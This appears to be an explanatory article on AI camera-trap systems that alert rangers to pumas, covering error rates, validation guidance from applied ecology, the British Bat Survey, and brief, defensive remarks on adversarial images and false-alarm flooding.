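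*Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* (Viswanathan, Bock and colleagues, 2026) describes a puma detection system that connects cameras to a small computer, which can send a message or set off lights and sounds about four seconds after an animal triggers the camera. If the detector finds nothing with a confidence above 0.25, the software treats the photograph as empty and never passes it to the classifier. In a test on 1,434 events, the system raised 8 false alarms and missed 12 of about 480 pumas.

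That error rate is low, but the designers chose not to combine several photographs of the same animal because waiting for more frames would delay the response. In some cases, an attacker would therefore have to fool the classifier on only one image.

An attacker would also have little time to edit a file before an alert system reads it, so they would probably need a patch or some other physical change, and these often fail outdoors. Alternatively, someone could, hypothetically, trigger so many false alarms that rangers stop responding. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms quickly undermine users' trust.

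Rangers may receive no alert for several reasons. Fergus reports that weak mobile signals affected a rhinoceros project in South Africa, and that elephants destroyed some of its cameras. Rangers could test the whole system by occasionally walking past each camera and checking that an alert arrives. Fergus's software keeps the original photographs, so staff can later run a slower model on them and count the animals that the live system missed. This would be too late to help those animals but would show which cameras need attention.

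### Current guidance on validation

In *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) advise ecologists, conservation groups and government agencies to retest a model on data not used in its training before using it in a new place. They also recommend reporting false positives and missed detections separately, and publishing results by species and region, because overall accuracy can hide both kinds of failure.

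They also recommend that projects decide in advance what error rates they can accept, ideally with the people who will use the results. A planner in a land-use dispute might accept many unnecessary checks to avoid missing a protected species, while a ranger team with one vehicle might tolerate fewer false alarms. Setting the limits beforehand also makes it harder for anyone to choose a cut-off because it gives the result they want.

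In the British Bat Survey, volunteers put out sound recorders and software identifies the calls. The survey favours settings that find as many bats as possible, and experts then check the results, especially for rare or easily confused species. The detections contribute to national population trends, but officials do not use them for law enforcement.

Ammar and colleagues pay less attention to deliberate attacks on monitoring equipment. They recommend routine adversarial testing for evidence from the internet, where people do try to evade detection. For example, sellers in the online wildlife trade may change the wording or images in their advertisements. A camera-trap project could run similar tests by adding some altered photographs to its own and recording how many its software and reviewers catch.

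Some of their advice on saving energy conflicts with this kind of checking. They encourage projects to keep only the data they need, which could tempt a camera-trap project to delete its blank photographs. They also ask projects that run models on field devices to document what the software discards. For camera traps, a written log would not be enough, because nobody can check a deleted photograph for a missed leopard. A project that can't store every blank frame could keep a random sample from each camera and all the frames from sites where a decision is pending.
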